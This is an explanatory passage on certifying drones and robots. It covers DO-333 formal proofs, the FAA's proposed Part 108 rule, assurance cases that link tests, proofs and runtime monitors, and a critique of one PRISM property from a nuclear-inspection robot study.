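DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal proofs, including model checking, to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and engineers must justify its assumptions and still run some tests on the actual hardware. A proof that the software always ends the flight when the drone leaves its volume would be well suited to DO-333. A mission success probability depends on wind, sensors and rotors as well as software, so it belongs in the safety assessment of the whole drone. Neural networks are hard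 to fit into DO-178C because engineers must trace code back to written requirements, while a network's behaviour comes from training data.

The United States is still changing its rules. Most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for such flights. The proposal includes aircraft standards, rules for separation from other traffic and a 400-foot ceiling, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

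Under the proposal, some manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position would also have to give way to drones. A collision model would then have to include the chance that a pilot fails to see the drone in time.

Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Its text is not public, so it is too early to say whether it will allow formal proofs or probabilistic models as evidence.

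### Joining proofs, tests and monitors into one argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a safety claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. SORA's last step requires something similar, a set of documents that together make what EASA calls "a robust safety case". For the claim that a drone flies away less than once per 10,000 hours, the argument could look like this:

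| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The drone leaves its volume less than once per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours of test flights |
| The termination system works at least nine times in ten | 30 successful trials |
| No common cause disables both | design review and deliberately induced failures |
| The software always triggers termination outside the volume | formal proof |
| Together, these give a flyaway rate below 10⁻⁴ | PRISM model |
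| Conditions in service match those in the tests | runtime monitor |

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) generated part of such an argument for a ground robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility, a scenario used only as an illustration. The robot drives past four points in a fixed order and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes a first threshold and stops it at a second.

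The team modelled the control logic without probabilities in RoboChart, a language for modelling robot software, and checked properties such as whether the safety controller can ever get stuck (it cannot). They also used a PRISM model, a Markov chain that adds chance events such as radiation spikes and entry into forbidden zones, to calculate results such as the probability of completing the patrol and the expected number of high-radiation exposures.

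A program written by the team then turns the PRISM results into an argument. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the program reruns PRISM and rebuilds the argument. The main claim is that the model has all the listed properties. Each property has its own smaller claim under the main one, linked to the formula and the PRISM result. Engineers still link the RoboChart results by hand.

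Engineers can also mark claims that depend on conditions in service. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the affected claim reopens and needs new evidence. The monitors are future work.

As with FRET, someone still has to check what each formula means. One published property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower "Caution" mode. Its formula is:

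P≥1 [ F (rad=1 & sw=1) ]

This formula only requires the robot to be in Caution mode (sw=1) at least once during warning-level radiation (rad=1). A robot that ignores the first warning but always reacts to a later one therefore satisfies it, while a robot that reacts correctly every time violates it if some patrols never meet such radiation. A formula that begins with G ("always"), like the runway requirement from RTX, would come closer to the intended meaning.

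The generated argument also contains no claims about whether the model's inputs are right. For example, the modeller sets the probability of entering a forbidden zone. An engineer would have to add evidence for that value, and reasons to believe that the model resembles the robot.

### How close is this to industrial practice?

In December 2025, 47 experts from universities, industry and government met to discuss the future of civilian drones. In their report on the workshop, *Computing on the Fly*, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) recommend research on probabilistic model checking and other formal methods that can handle AI models with millions of parameters. They expect this to take five to eight years, and allow four to six years for developing a way to certify drones that combines formal verification of critical parts with continuous monitoring.

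These timescales suggest that probabilistic model checking is not yet a routine part of drone approval, but they concern large fleets and neural networks. A model of a flyaway with two possible failures is small enough for PRISM to solve in moments, and the difficult part is justifying its failure rates.
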